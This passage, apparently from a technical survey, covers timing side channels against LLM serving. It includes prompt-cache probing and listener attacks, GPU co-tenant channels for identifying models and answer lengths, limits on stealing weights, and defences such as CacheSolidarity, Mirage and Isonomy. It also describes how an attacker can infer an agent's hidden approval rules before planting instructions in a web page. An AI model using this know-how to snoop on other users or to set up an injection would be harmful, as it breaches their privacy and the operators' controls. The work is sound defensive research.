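| Four instances, router follows the cache | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four instances, router follows the cache | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Two instances take turns, one probe | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Four instances take turns, one probe | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Four instances take turns, one probe for each | 1,024 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
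| One 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

A single probe tests only one instance's cache. If the provider routes requests at random among four instances, one probe has a 25% chance of reaching the instance that holds the victim's text, and four probes have a 68% chance of reaching it at least once. But ordinary customers miss the cache just as often, so a provider that ignores the cache when routing requests also loses most of the savings from caching. Wu and colleagues also raised the problem of reaching the right GPU, and noted that some serving software already directs requests to where the matching results are stored.

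At high load, eviction becomes the main obstacle, as it was for PromptPeek. At three-quarters of capacity, the listeners' advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. It was lowest when the cache was 94% full, because the server had evicted the victim's text in 26 to 32% of the trials that should have produced a cache hit. The attacker's own requests also contribute to eviction. In the 70-billion-parameter test at half of capacity, they helped evict the victim's text before the probe arrived in 37 to 54% of such trials.

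No one has tested the attack over the internet. When Sun and Xiao put an encrypted gateway between the attacker and the server, the advantage was still 0.88 to 0.98, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.13% to between 2.5% and 2.9%. At those higher rates, if one candidate in 100 is in the cache, at most about 29% of the positive answers would be right. Sun and Xiao didn't measure the effect of requests arriving out of order after travelling a long distance. With two front-end servers in the same cluster, reordering cut the advantage to 0.38, although leaving longer gaps between the groups restored it to 0.93.

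The attack tests only for known texts and doesn't reconstruct an unknown prompt token by token. It could still help an attacker guess a missing detail in a form if a long stretch of fixed wording follows the detail, because a correct guess then matches that wording too. If the detail comes at the end, a correct guess may match only one more 16-token block, which is too little to detect on a busy server.

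Checking known texts can still reveal what somebody is interested in. In one test, a victim asked questions about a collection of 48 Wikipedia articles, and the software added relevant passages to each prompt. The attacker had to work out which of four passages the software had retrieved first. The attack was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half of capacity, compared with 25% for guessing. The test assumed that the attacker knew when the victim asked each question.

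### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

Abu Bakar and Sun and Xiao agree about the probe's own response time. If hits and misses follow bell curves with the same spread, the best possible advantage from one measurement is

2Φ(d/2) − 1

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Abu Bakar's d of 0.78 without workers corresponds to an advantage of 0.30, and the d of 0.21 with two workers corresponds to 0.08. The second figure is well within the range of −0.03 to 0.19 that Sun and Xiao measured for 1,024-token texts under load.

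The papers draw different conclusions about an attack because they use different signals. Traffic adds delays that can hide a 68-millisecond saving in one response, but it does much less to hide whether one listener or five shared a step with the requests before them.

The two sets of experiments also used different equipment and traffic. Abu Bakar's server had real users, but Abu Bakar doesn't report how much of its capacity the workers used. Sun and Xiao controlled the load precisely but used recorded and simulated traffic on their own servers. Nobody has yet published a test of the listener attack on a commercial service.

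A provider therefore can't assume its cache is safe just because hits and misses look alike when the server is busy. Pennas and colleagues propose a defence that isolates suspicious text only when hits and misses can be told apart. If that check relies on the probe's response time, the defence could switch protection off at loads where listeners' attacks still work.

Load also varies over the day. Abu Bakar warns that an attacker can wait for a quiet period, and a cache that keeps entries for up to 24 hours leaves plenty of time for that. Sun and Xiao point out that if a provider guarantees how long entries stay in the cache, it removes the main reason their attack failed at high load.

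## What can a program on the same machine learn about a neighbour's model?

A program running on the same machine as someone else's model can often tell when the model is working, how long its answers are and which of a list of known models it is. It infers this from how much work the neighbour does, without reading the neighbour's data. No such program has recovered the weights of a large model.

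The attacker doesn't need an account with the victim's service, but does have to rent part of the hardware it runs on.

### How tenants share a GPU

Programs sharing an NVIDIA GPU take turns by default, which is called time-slicing. Each program has the whole GPU for up to a few milliseconds, then the next one runs. A feature called Multi-Process Service lets several small programs run at once instead.

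Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced in 2020, divides one GPU into as many as seven instances. Each has its own compute units, memory and share of the GPU's cache. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which every tenant gets an instance inside a container, a lightweight way of separating programs, and all the containers share a GPU driver. A cloud provider can also rent out whole GPUs in a server that holds several.

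| Arrangement | What each tenant gets | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | The whole GPU, in turns | Everything on the GPU |
| Multi-Process Service | Part of the GPU's capacity | The GPU's cache and memory |
| Multi-Instance GPU | Separate compute units, cache and memory | The circuit board and its connection to the host |
| Whole GPU | One GPU | Host memory and sometimes links between GPUs |

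The largest services are probably the least exposed to such neighbours, because a model that fills every GPU in a server has no neighbours. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) expect customers to use MIG mostly for light workloads, since a service with many users needs more hardware than one instance provides.

### Getting onto the victim's machine

Suppose a cloud places each new program at random on one of N machines. After k launches, the chance that at least one program has landed beside the victim is

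1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ

With 1,000 machines, an attacker needs about 2,300 launches for a 90% chance.

Real clouds don't place programs at random, and attackers can exploit the pattern to share a server with a target. *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) traces this work back to Ristenpart and colleagues, who used the cloud's tendency to place virtual machines close together if they started at about the same time. Later researchers identified individual physical servers on Google Cloud Run, which starts and stops customers' programs automatically, and used its automatic scaling to get their programs onto the same servers as their targets. *Kumo* (2026) points out that attackers on such services can't see where a program runs but can improve their odds by launching it repeatedly.

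These studies don't give the odds that an attacker renting from a GPU cloud would be placed on the same machine as a particular language model. In the main GPU attacks, researchers ran both the attacker's and the victim's programs themselves. A cloud may have few machines with a given type of GPU, which would help an attacker, but many of those machines may have no space left to rent.

The attacker also has to recognise the right machine. If the victim runs a public service, the attacker could send it requests and check whether their own program slows down at the same moments.

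### Taking turns on one GPU

Early attacks relied on performance counters, which record hardware activity such as memory accesses. After researchers used them in 2018 to spy on other programs, NVIDIA restricted the counters to privileged users. *Leaky DNN* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) bypassed the restriction by installing an older driver on the attacker's virtual machine, according to *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026).

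*Leaky DNN* describes an attack on three small neural networks that another virtual machine was training on the same GPU. When a GPU switches between programs, the first program's work affects how the second one runs. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, these effects revealed the networks' layers and their sizes.

Kim and colleagues' attack works without counters or an old driver. They found that a time slice lasts at most about 2.1 milliseconds on three generations of NVIDIA consumer GPUs. Their program runs an empty loop that takes 2.5 milliseconds, so the loop can't finish in one slice. It has to wait until the victim's turn ends to complete the last 0.4 milliseconds.

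The loop's running time therefore includes exactly one of the victim's slices. If the victim runs for 0.5 milliseconds, the loop takes about 3.2 milliseconds, including 0.2 for switching. If the victim runs for 1.5 milliseconds, the loop takes about 4.2 milliseconds. By repeating the loop, the attacker records how long the victim's slices last.

The researchers used these recordings to identify which of 20 image-recognition networks somebody was training. The average F1 score was 94.4%, while random guessing would be right 5% of the time. Other programs running on the GPU made the attack less reliable. The score was 86% when the number of background programs was the same during practice and attack, but when the number changed, it averaged 68% and fell as low as 50%.

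### Inferring an agent's instructions

*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of loop to infer whether an AI agent's hidden instructions told it to ask a person before taking consequential actions, such as deleting files, or to go ahead without asking. An attacker might want to know this before trying to trick the agent with instructions planted in a web page.

The agent ran on Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model. The hidden instructions affect how the model processes the text after them, including which experts it uses. The serving software ran each selected expert separately, so different choices took different amounts of time. The instructions were already in the KV cache, and both versions of them had the same number of tokens, so the attacker wasn't just measuring the length of the prompt.

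The attack identified the setting with a balanced accuracy of 94.2% when the victim and attacker shared a MIG instance of an A100, a data-centre GPU. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for the two settings, so this is an advantage of 0.88. The attack was still right 88.8% of the time on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both settings, so that nobody could have told the settings apart from its decisions alone.

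The attacker relied on prior knowledge of both possible sets of instructions, the exact task and the order of the requests, and had practised with both settings on the same GPU. No other tenant was using that instance.

The attack is also easy to notice. It raised the victim's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. With longer pauses between measurements, the response time was 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5%.

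The attack by Fu and colleagues may not work at all on common serving engines. They examined vLLM's code for mixture-of-experts models, which combines the experts' work into larger operations. In all 360 decode steps they recorded, vLLM started the same sequence of 216 operations. However, their attack observes prefill, which they didn't examine in vLLM.

### Across partitions of one GPU

A timing program in a neighbouring MIG instance detected none of the agent's activity, so partitioning stops the time-slice attack. But Gu, Levine and colleagues found another signal that crosses between instances on the H100 and H200, two newer data-centre GPUs.

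GPU programs consist of many short functions called kernels (unrelated to operating system kernels). On these GPUs, launching a kernel triggers a memory barrier, which makes certain memory operations finish before others begin. The barrier also delays memory reads in other instances. The attacker repeatedly times one type of read, which takes about 0.7% longer while a neighbour is launching kernels.

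One run of a small language model launched about 19,000 kernels. The timing of these launches differs between models, and kernels follow one another more quickly during decode than during prefill. The attack used three-second recordings to identify which of 20 public language models was running, with an F1 score of 94.3%.

The attacker can also estimate how long an answer is from how long decoding takes. On GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the attack found the exact number of output tokens for 97.4% of answers between 30 and 100 tokens long.

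In these tests, the victim handled one request at a time and nobody else used the GPU. If a model processes several requests together, the attacker may see several answers end but can't tell which length belongs to which request. The attack also fails on the older A100, where kernel launches don't trigger these barriers. NVIDIA told the researchers that its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate instances better and weaken the signal.

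Partitions also leak in other ways. *Veiled Pathways* (2024) uses changes in the memory's clock frequency to send a signal between MIG instances. Gu, Levine and colleagues also describe attacks that measure competition for PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of the machine. These attacks work only if the victim moves a lot of data over the connection, for example by training a model or running one too large for the GPU's memory.

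Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) exploited the translation lookaside buffer, a small cache of memory addresses, on GPUs shared between virtual machines. An earlier attack on this buffer worked across MIG instances on older GPUs, but only while the victim was loading its model. NVIDIA says it has closed that channel in the H100 generation.

### Power and temperature

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used the power and temperature readings that an ordinary user can request from an NVIDIA GPU. Larger models draw more power and heat the GPU faster. They recorded both readings about seven times a second for two minutes while a model ran continuously.

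Researchers trained classifiers on eight public translation and text models from four families. The classifiers identified the family 89% of the time on average. For two of the families, they then identified the number of layers or attention heads (the parallel comparisons within a layer) every time.

The second result is less impressive than it sounds because one of the families, from Meta, contained only two models, with 12 and 24 layers in each half. The classifier had to choose between these two known designs rather than work out the structure of an unfamiliar model.

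The researchers also describe an attacker in a separate MIG instance, but they made their recordings on an A40, a GPU that doesn't support MIG. Fu and colleagues provide some evidence that the attack could work on a partitioned GPU. On a partitioned A100, one user's program sent a message by alternating between computing and idling, and a second user in another instance recovered all 25,920 bits from the board's power readings. Because the sender was cooperating, the test shows that a user can detect activity in another instance through power readings, but it doesn't show that those readings reveal a neighbour's model.

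### Links between GPUs

Many servers connect their GPUs directly through NVLink, a fast link that lets one GPU use another's memory. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023), researchers used this link on an NVIDIA DGX-1 server to disturb a second GPU's hardware cache, which is distinct from a prompt cache. SecurityWeek reports that they could recover the pattern of cache hits and misses of a program on that GPU and use it to identify the program. Gu, Levine and colleagues note that the attacker needs access to the victim GPU's memory.

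*NVBleed* (2025) measures traffic on the NVLink connections themselves. It tests this on a DGX-1 with P100 GPUs (2016) and on a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s (2017), and shows that a program on one GPU can send hidden messages to a program on another. In its two side-channel attacks, the spy and victim were inside the same virtual machine, so the results don't show that one cloud customer can spy on another over NVLink.

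### Through the server's memory

In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (November 2026), Song, Cao and colleagues attacked a victim that had its own GPU, with no direct link to the attacker's. The two GPUs shared only the server's memory and the controller that manages access to it.

When a GPU writes to host memory, the server first translates the address. It keeps recent translations in a small cache, but a program that writes to many different parts of memory soon needs more translations than the cache can hold. The server then has to look up the missing ones in tables in host memory. These lookups compete with the attacker's reads and slow them down. The attacker detects this by timing reads of only their own memory.

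In a controlled test, a victim that wrote 4 GB per second to a small area of memory did not clearly slow the attacker's reads. When it wrote at the same rate to a large area, the reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer. The slowdown disappeared when the researchers switched off address translation and returned when they switched it back on.

The language models in the main tests used host memory because the researchers had kept part of each model there, a method called offloading that lets a model run on a GPU too small to hold it. The model keeps writing to host memory while it generates an answer, so the length of the slowdown indicates the length of the answer.

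When the researchers set the output lengths in advance, the attacker's estimates for a newly started victim had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the actual lengths. The attack ranked the answers by length almost perfectly, though its token counts could still be wrong. When the researchers let the model stop by itself, with a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80.

The 0.99 figure also excludes runs in which the attack couldn't separate one answer from the next. On three larger models, the attack succeeded with only six of nine newly started victims. Requests had to be at least about two seconds apart. On most models, a simple measure of how busy the victim was sorted answers into short, medium and long just as well.

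### Detecting refusals

Song, Cao and colleagues also tested whether the attacker could tell that a model had refused a request. Detection works only if refusals are much shorter than other answers.

| Victim's model | Balanced accuracy at detecting refusals |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 95.5% in one run |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 65% and 82%; a third run failed |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | No better than guessing in one run; two others failed |
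| Mistral, 7 billion | No signal in three runs |

The best result comes from the smallest model and 44 prompts, half of which it refused. Refusals are usually rarer than that. If the attack identified both refusals and other answers correctly 95.5% of the time, but the model refused only 2% of requests, about 70% of the detected refusals would be false alarms. The attack failed on Mistral because the model refused only two of 22 prohibited requests and answered the rest at full length.

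An attacker who can tell that a neighbour's model has refused a request learns a little about what the user asked, but not the question itself or who asked it.

### Which services the memory attack can reach

The attack works on victims that write to host memory almost continuously, averaging about 2 GB per second or more. One victim ran a 14-billion-parameter model on SGLang with part of its weights in host memory. It generated about three tokens per second, which is too slow for most chatbots.

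The researchers also tried the attack on a standard installation of vLLM with LMCache, which moves parts of the KV cache to host memory. The attack never did better than guessing, whether they tested with mostly cache hits, only misses, 48 requests at once or a very small cache. LMCache writes in short bursts and is idle in between, so its average rate may be too low for the attack to work.

The length and refusal attacks also need other memory traffic on the server to amplify the signal. The attacker can generate this traffic, but the provider could notice the resources it uses.

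On servers with unified memory, which the processor and GPU share, the processor's cache is another channel. Fu and colleagues cite *GhostAccess* (2026), which uses it to identify the design and size of another tenant's model.

### Has any remote channel stolen a model's weights?

None of these attacks recovered the weights of a large model. At most, they identified the model from a list the attacker had prepared, or revealed how many layers and attention heads it had. An attacker who identifies a public model can download its weights. A company's secret model won't be on the list, but its layer count may still be useful to a competitor.

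Knowing a model's architecture can also help an attacker fool it. Chaudhuri and colleagues used the leaked details to build substitutes for two image-recognition models, then altered images until the substitutes misclassified them. The same images fooled the original models 83 to 99% of the time.

Weights are harder to steal because the amount of work a model does depends mostly on the number of weights, not their values. There is also a lot of data to copy. Gu, Levine and colleagues sent up to 1,570 bits per second between MIG instances with a cooperating sender. At that rate, copying a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 112 billion bits, would take more than two years. A cooperating sender would need to have the weights already, and an unwilling victim reveals far less.

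Attackers with physical access to the server have done better. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes Hermes, an attack that reconstructed a neural network exactly by using an attached device to record data on the server's PCIe connection. The server sends the model's weights over this connection, so the attacker can copy them instead of inferring them.

Mohammadi and colleagues cite BarraCUDA, which recovered weights from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions, but only for convolutional layers, which are used mainly in image recognition. The attack in *Kraken*, which used an antenna a metre away, isn't yet practical.

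An attacker can also steal weights from a distance without using a side channel. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, which corrupts the GPU's records of where data is stored so that the attacker can read anything in the GPU's memory, including a model. This is a fault attack, so defences against timing measurements wouldn't stop it. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite researchers who extracted one layer of OpenAI models by studying the answers to ordinary API requests.

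### What separate hardware prevents

The table shows how far a provider has to separate tenants to stop each channel.

| Channel | Separate MIG instances | Separate GPUs | Separate servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time slices | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Memory barriers | Doesn't stop it on the H100 and H200 | Stops it | Stops it |
| Power readings | Don't stop it if tenants can read the whole board's power | Stop it if tenants can read only their own GPU | Stop it |
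| NVLink | Not tested | Don't stop it if tenants share the links | Stop it if the links stay within one server |
| Host memory | Not tested | Don't stop it if the GPUs share a memory controller | Stop it |

A separate server for each customer is the most complete of these defences but the most expensive, because the provider can't fill unused capacity with other customers' work. A cheaper option against the host-memory attack is to put tenants on different memory controllers, which some servers with two processors allow. In a test by Song, Cao and colleagues, a victim on the same controller delayed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds for a victim on the other controller.

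Providers can also make it harder for an attacker to reach the victim's server. *Bit of a Close Talker* proposes a scheduler that tends to keep different users apart without giving each one their own machines.

Restricting performance counters stopped one generation of attacks, but newer attacks time the attacker's own work with ordinary functions. Removing precise timers would disrupt legitimate programs, and Kim and colleagues expect attackers to find other ways to measure time. Power and temperature readings are easier to withhold. NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that operators should turn these readings off for sensitive uses of MIG and confidential computing.

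Victims can hide some signals themselves. To conceal how much host memory a program uses, Song, Cao and colleagues made it write to a constant 256 MB, which made the attack no better than guessing. They didn't measure how much this would slow down a real service. Fu and colleagues took the approval rule out of the agent's instructions and had a separate program enforce it. The timing attack then did no better than guessing, but their test used only a fixed set of actions that the program could already classify.

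### What confidential computing leaves visible

Confidential computing runs a program in a protected environment that even the cloud provider isn't supposed to read. Jain and colleagues explain that on NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell GPUs, it encrypts data travelling between the processor and GPU, and between GPUs in the same protected group. Someone who recorded traffic on the PCIe connection, as in Hermes, would no longer see the weights.

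The hardware controls who can read the GPU's own memory, but the weights inside remain unencrypted because the GPU needs them constantly and decrypting them each time would be too slow. Jain and colleagues warn that somebody who could probe the memory directly might still recover the weights. They put the added delay from confidential computing at about 10 to 20%.

Encryption hides the contents of a transfer, but not when it happens or how much data it contains. It also doesn't affect when the GPU starts a kernel, how long an answer takes or how much power the chip draws. A neighbour who can measure any of these might learn the length of an answer or recognise a model. An observer on the network can still see the sizes and times of the service's messages to its users.

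NVIDIA's documentation describes cache attacks as mitigated under confidential computing, and lists MIG instances as a supported arrangement. Gu, Levine and colleagues found that memory barriers still cross between MIG instances. They couldn't test whether their attack works when confidential computing is on, because NVIDIA hadn't yet released the driver needed to combine it with MIG.

The host-memory attack hasn't been tested under confidential computing either. The attack depends on how many parts of memory the victim writes to, which encryption alone wouldn't change. But Song, Cao and colleagues saw no signal when data passed through a temporary buffer on its way to or from the GPU. The H100 uses such buffers for encrypted transfers, so confidential computing might still block the attack.

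## Can a provider share a cache and hide who used it?

A provider can only partly hide who used a shared cache. It can make it much harder for customers to reconstruct each other's prompts while keeping most of the savings from sharing. But if a customer can notice any benefit from text that others have sent, an attacker can in principle use that benefit to check whether somebody sent a particular text. Separate caches remove this leak, but they reduce a server's capacity by anywhere from a few percent to more than half, depending on how finely the provider separates them.

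### What separate caches cost

A provider can partition the cache so that each customer has their own part, or salt the cache keys. Either way, customers can no longer reuse each other's results.

The loss in throughput depends on how much text customers have in common. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao (2026) measured it on two GPUs running copies of an 8-billion-parameter model. One workload was mostly continuing conversations, and in the other, customers asked about the same documents more often. The table gives each arrangement's throughput at full load, relative to full sharing. The last row follows from the paper's other results.

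| Who can reuse a result | Conversations: tokens from cache | Conversations: throughput | Documents: tokens from cache | Documents: throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 61.8% | 100% | 56.8% | 100% |
| The same account | 59.7% | 94.5% | 46.1% | 80.2% |
| Nobody | 0% | About 38% | 0% | About 43% |

The throughput of a full server is roughly inversely proportional to the share of prompt tokens it has to compute. In the document workload, full sharing leaves 43.2% of the tokens to compute, while separate accounts leave 53.9%. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.80, which matches the measurement. Separate accounts reduce throughput only slightly in the first workload because people continuing a conversation mostly reuse their own text.

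The loss can be much larger when many customers use the same long text. *Mirage* reports a test in which 64 customers shared a prefix on a server close to its capacity. Partitioning the cache raised the time to first token from 542 to 1,858 milliseconds, because the GPU had to process the prefix again for each customer.

Giving each account its own cache also doesn't protect against an attacker inside the victim's account, such as another user of the same app. In the Isonomy experiments, such an attacker correctly picked the victim's prompt out of eight candidates in 27.7% of trials with separate caches and 28.3% with no protection, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

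The provider must also include the salt in the keys of every cache layer. Sun and Xiao cite an attack on a second, shared layer whose keys did not include it.

### Sharing only text that looks harmless

SafeKV keeps every new cache entry private until a detector has cleared it. The detector first applies fixed rules to find private data such as phone numbers. It sends unclear cases to a small language model, and the hardest ones to the model that serves customers. SafeKV also stops sharing an entry if a few users access it suspiciously often. Its designers report that it blocks more than 94% of attacks.

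Pennas and colleagues built their own version of SafeKV because its code wasn't public. Their version protected 97% of prompts containing private information, averaged over four datasets. The rules settled 62.5% of prompts in 6.5 milliseconds on average. The small model settled another 32% but took 1.8 seconds on average, during which other customers couldn't reuse the text. The detector missed indirect statements such as "I pick up insulin weekly".

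CachePrune, from the team behind PromptPeek, also shares only text it classifies as harmless. At its strictest, it shares only fixed system prompts and retrieved documents. KVGov, the defence proposed by Addagada, can apply a salt from the point where a customer's own text begins, so customers share only the template before that point. It also adds random delays.

Even a perfect detector wouldn't prevent every privacy leak, because the use of harmless text can itself be sensitive. A clinic's leaflet about HIV treatment is public, but a patient may not want anyone to know that their question retrieved it. The retrieval attack described earlier, which picked the right passage out of four, works on this kind of shared document.

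### CacheSolidarity and its flags

CacheSolidarity, the defence by Pennas and colleagues, tracks who reuses cached text without considering what the text means. Each cache block has an owner, the customer who first sent its text, and a flag that restricts further sharing.

Suppose customer 1 sends two blocks of standard instructions followed by a block with the name Ada Smith. Customer 2 sends the same instructions with a different name. The second request reuses the instructions, and CacheSolidarity flags the last block the two prompts share. If customer 3 now guesses Ada Smith, they can reuse the instructions but not the block with the name, so the correct guess looks like a miss.

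But if customer 3 had come before customer 2, the correct guess would have been a full hit. The paper's security theorem does not cover this case. It also does not cover secrets in a prompt's first block, which has no earlier block to flag.

Pennas and colleagues report that CacheSolidarity protected 96% of prompts with private information. The unprotected 4% are mostly prompts where a language model guessed the private detail on its first try, so an attacker with a more accurate model would succeed more often. An attacker who already has a complete document needs only one try.

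The defence increased cache reuse by up to 70% and reduced latency by up to 30% compared with separate caches. In the Isonomy experiments, which used a template that CacheSolidarity had already flagged, an attacker choosing among eight candidates did no better than guessing.

Sun and Xiao tested the defense's code with protection always on. Their listener attack, which times requests waiting behind a guess, detected the first reuse by another customer with an advantage of about 0.98. They also found that the flags leak information.

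Under CacheSolidarity's rules, an attacker with two accounts could use the flags to learn whether somebody else has sent particular blocks. The attacker's first account sends blocks A, B and C. If the victim then sends A and B followed by something else, CacheSolidarity flags B. The attacker's second account then sends A, B and C. If it can reuse all three blocks, the victim hasn't sent A and B. If it can reuse only the first two, B has a flag, so somebody else has sent A and B.

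In the tests, an attacker could use the flags to infer what the victim had sent, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. The researchers took these measurements after fixing a bug in the public code that left old flags on reused blocks. The leak comes from the design, because the victim's request changes what other customers can reuse later.

### Delaying the hit

A provider can also serve everyone from one cache but delay hits until they look like misses. Gu and colleagues suggested this in their audit, noting that the provider would still save GPU time. Sun and Xiao tested the best possible version, in which the delay keeps the response to the attacker's guess from revealing anything. The listener attack, which doesn't use that response, still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 from a single guess on both vLLM and SGLang.

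Delaying all responses at random also delays the listeners' responses, but the delays have to be very long to hide a hit. KVGov adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. Addagada found that this stopped PromptPeek in a simulation where a hit took 5 milliseconds and a miss took 50. The gap can be larger in the listener attack, because a hit can make the listeners finish a whole step (about 156 milliseconds) earlier.

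Suppose the attacker places k listeners in the step before the guess and k in the step after it, and compares the two groups' average finishing times. According to Sun and Xiao, the advantage is at least

2Φ(s ÷ (2√(σₑ² + 2σ²/k))) − 1

where s is the time a hit saves, σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, σₑ is that of the engine's own timing, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

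With one listener on each side, and ignoring the engine's own variation, the difference between two noisy times has a standard deviation of √2 × 20, or 28.3 milliseconds. The best cut-off is halfway between the two cases, 78 milliseconds or 2.76 standard deviations from each. Since Φ(2.76) is 0.997, the advantage is 0.994.

Because the formula is a lower bound, it also gives the least noise that could reduce the advantage to 0.1. The table shows this minimum for a saving of 156 milliseconds. The last column uses a similar formula for exponential delays, which are usually short but occasionally very long.

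| Listeners on each side | Standard deviation of normal delays | Average exponential delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 seconds | 0.74 seconds |
| 8 | 1.24 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Delays can't be negative, so normally distributed delays with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds would have to average at least two or three seconds. When the researchers added exponentially distributed delays to real measurements, the delays had to average 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, or 9 to 16 times the time saved by caching. Few chatbot users would accept delays at the upper end of that range.

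KVGov's noise was effective only against small savings. It reduced the advantage to 0.67 for a 256-token hit that saved 10 milliseconds.

### Mirage: slowing down repeated guesses

*Mirage* (November 2026) describes a defence that adds delays only when a customer seems to be guessing. An attacker reconstructing a secret has to try many continuations of the same opening text, or prefix, so Mirage counts each account's new continuations after a sensitive prefix. By default, the first gets a normal response. If the same account quickly tries a second, Mirage starts delaying all of that account's responses for that prefix.

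The delay holds the first token until roughly the 97th percentile of current response times for misses, so nearly all hits and misses arrive after the same interval. Mirage delays the rest of the stream by the same amount, because otherwise the tokens that accumulated would arrive in a burst and reveal the delay. It also shuffles the order of simultaneous responses for that prefix, which defeats PromptPeek's method.

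On a 14-billion-parameter model, Mirage cut the success rates of three attacks: Early Bird from 92.4% to 0.2%, InputSnatch from 59.4% to 0.4%, and OptiLeak from 68.8% to zero. On a smaller model, an ordinary first request took 150 milliseconds with Mirage, almost the same as without it, and requests during an attack took 418 milliseconds.

The security proof counts bits of information. To recover a secret of H bits almost with certainty, an attacker needs at least

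N + (H − N) ÷ δ

guesses, where N is the number of undelayed guesses, each assumed to reveal at most one bit, and δ is the most information a delayed guess can reveal. A random eight-digit account number has 26.6 bits. With one free guess and the paper's estimate of 0.06 for δ, an attacker needs at least 427 guesses.

That estimate is uncertain, as the paper acknowledges, because it comes from one classifier, and a better one might extract more. The δ of 0.06 was calculated from a classifier's score of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. On the largest model, a different classifier, which used the gaps between tokens, scored 0.63. The same calculation then gives a δ of 0.26, which lowers the minimum to about 100 guesses.

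Each account's undelayed first guess matters more to somebody checking for a known document. An attacker with ten accounts can test ten documents without triggering any delays. When Sun and Xiao replayed Mirage's rules on their own measurements, they detected nothing from delayed guesses but got an advantage of about 0.24 from each account's first guess at a 7,168-token text.

An attacker can also wait for Mirage's count to fall before trying again. In a test that reset the count before every guess and kept the victim's text in the cache throughout, the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time. *Mirage* treats this as unrealistic because a busy server would evict the text during the long waits. But the text would stay in the cache if the provider promised to keep entries for hours.

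### Isonomy: timing each request as if it had missed

Isonomy, also from November 2026, treats every request as separate by default, even requests from the same account. All requests can still share one cache, but Isonomy delays the first token of a cache hit until it would have been ready after a miss. Sun and Xiao use the term "miss twin" for the hypothetical version of the request that misses the cache.

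Suppose a prompt has 7,168 cached tokens and 500 new ones, and each step processes up to 2,048 tokens in 156 milliseconds. The actual request needs one step but its twin would need four, so Isonomy releases the first token after about 0.62 seconds, plus any time in the queue. The GPU does other work during the delay. The bill and the reported number of cached tokens also match the twin's.

Isonomy can set the release time in two ways. In prediction mode, it calculates when the twin would finish and adds a small random margin, as it does for real misses. In execution mode, it reserves the twin's place in each step and fills it with other requests' work where possible. This reproduces the timing directly, but the server often has no suitable work waiting and must process dummy tokens instead.

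In the two workloads above, prediction mode kept 98.4% and 97.7% of the throughput of full sharing, more than separate accounts did. Execution mode kept only 47.7% and 51.2%. In the conversation workload, Isonomy's prediction mode delayed hits by an average of 340 milliseconds and misses by 19 milliseconds.

The design also covers the router, which most other defences ignore. A cache-aware router sends a hit to the server holding the text, which may be busy, and a miss to a less busy one. A defence that imitates a miss on the server holding the text therefore gets the timing wrong. In a test where a second server had just become available, such a defence gave the attacker an advantage of about 0.4. Isonomy calculates the twin's timing on the server the router would have chosen without the hidden text, and the attacker detected nothing.

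In tests on two, four and eight servers, a single guess gave an attacker no detectable advantage against either mode. But traffic already obscured much of the timing, so even without a defence, the upper bound on the advantage was at most 0.25 for 7,168-token hits and 0.09 for 2,048-token hits. A server with less traffic would be a harder test of both modes.

### Can customers notice each other's work?

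Isonomy doesn't hide a hit from requests waiting behind it, so the listener attack remains possible if customers can tell how much work the server is doing for others. Sun and Xiao call this "load visibility" and limit the design to services where it is too low to measure.

They prove that listeners' advantage in detecting a hit is at most

Λ(hit) + Λ(miss)

where Λ is their advantage in noticing that the request is there at all, measured separately for a hit and a miss. If listeners can't tell whether somebody sent a 100,000-token prompt, they can't tell whether the server skipped part of it either.

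The researchers tested this on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Gemini APIs. They sent either a 64-token prompt or one of about 98,000 to 131,000 tokens, with four short listeners just before it and 16 just after. The response to the long prompt was clearly slower, but the listeners showed no detectable difference.

This null result doesn't rule out an attack. The listeners may never have shared a server with the long prompt, and an attacker might find a way to make them share one. The burst measurement on Gemini had an upper bound of 0.148, which the theorem requires doubling to 0.296, so the data rule out a strong signal but not a moderate one. The researchers also tried giving the prompts a shared prefix, because OpenAI sends a request to a machine that holds its prefix. They again found no signal, but they ran only 196 trials per service.

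### Why a benefit is also a signal

In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao prove that no defence can let customers benefit from a shared cache without revealing something about what others have sent. If a customer gets faster responses because others have sent the same text, the customer's response times depend on what others have sent, and an attacker in that position can learn something from those times.

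The researchers first define a defence's leakage by comparing a case where the victim sends a certain text with one where the victim sends random text of the same length. The leakage ε is the largest advantage that any group of other customers, within the provider's rate limits, can have in telling the two cases apart. These customers may use everything they receive, including response times, bills and error messages.

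If k other accounts have sent a text, the most that any one customer can gain from it on average is

gain ≤ R × k × ε

where R is the range of whatever the customer cares about. For waiting times of between zero and ten seconds, R is ten seconds.

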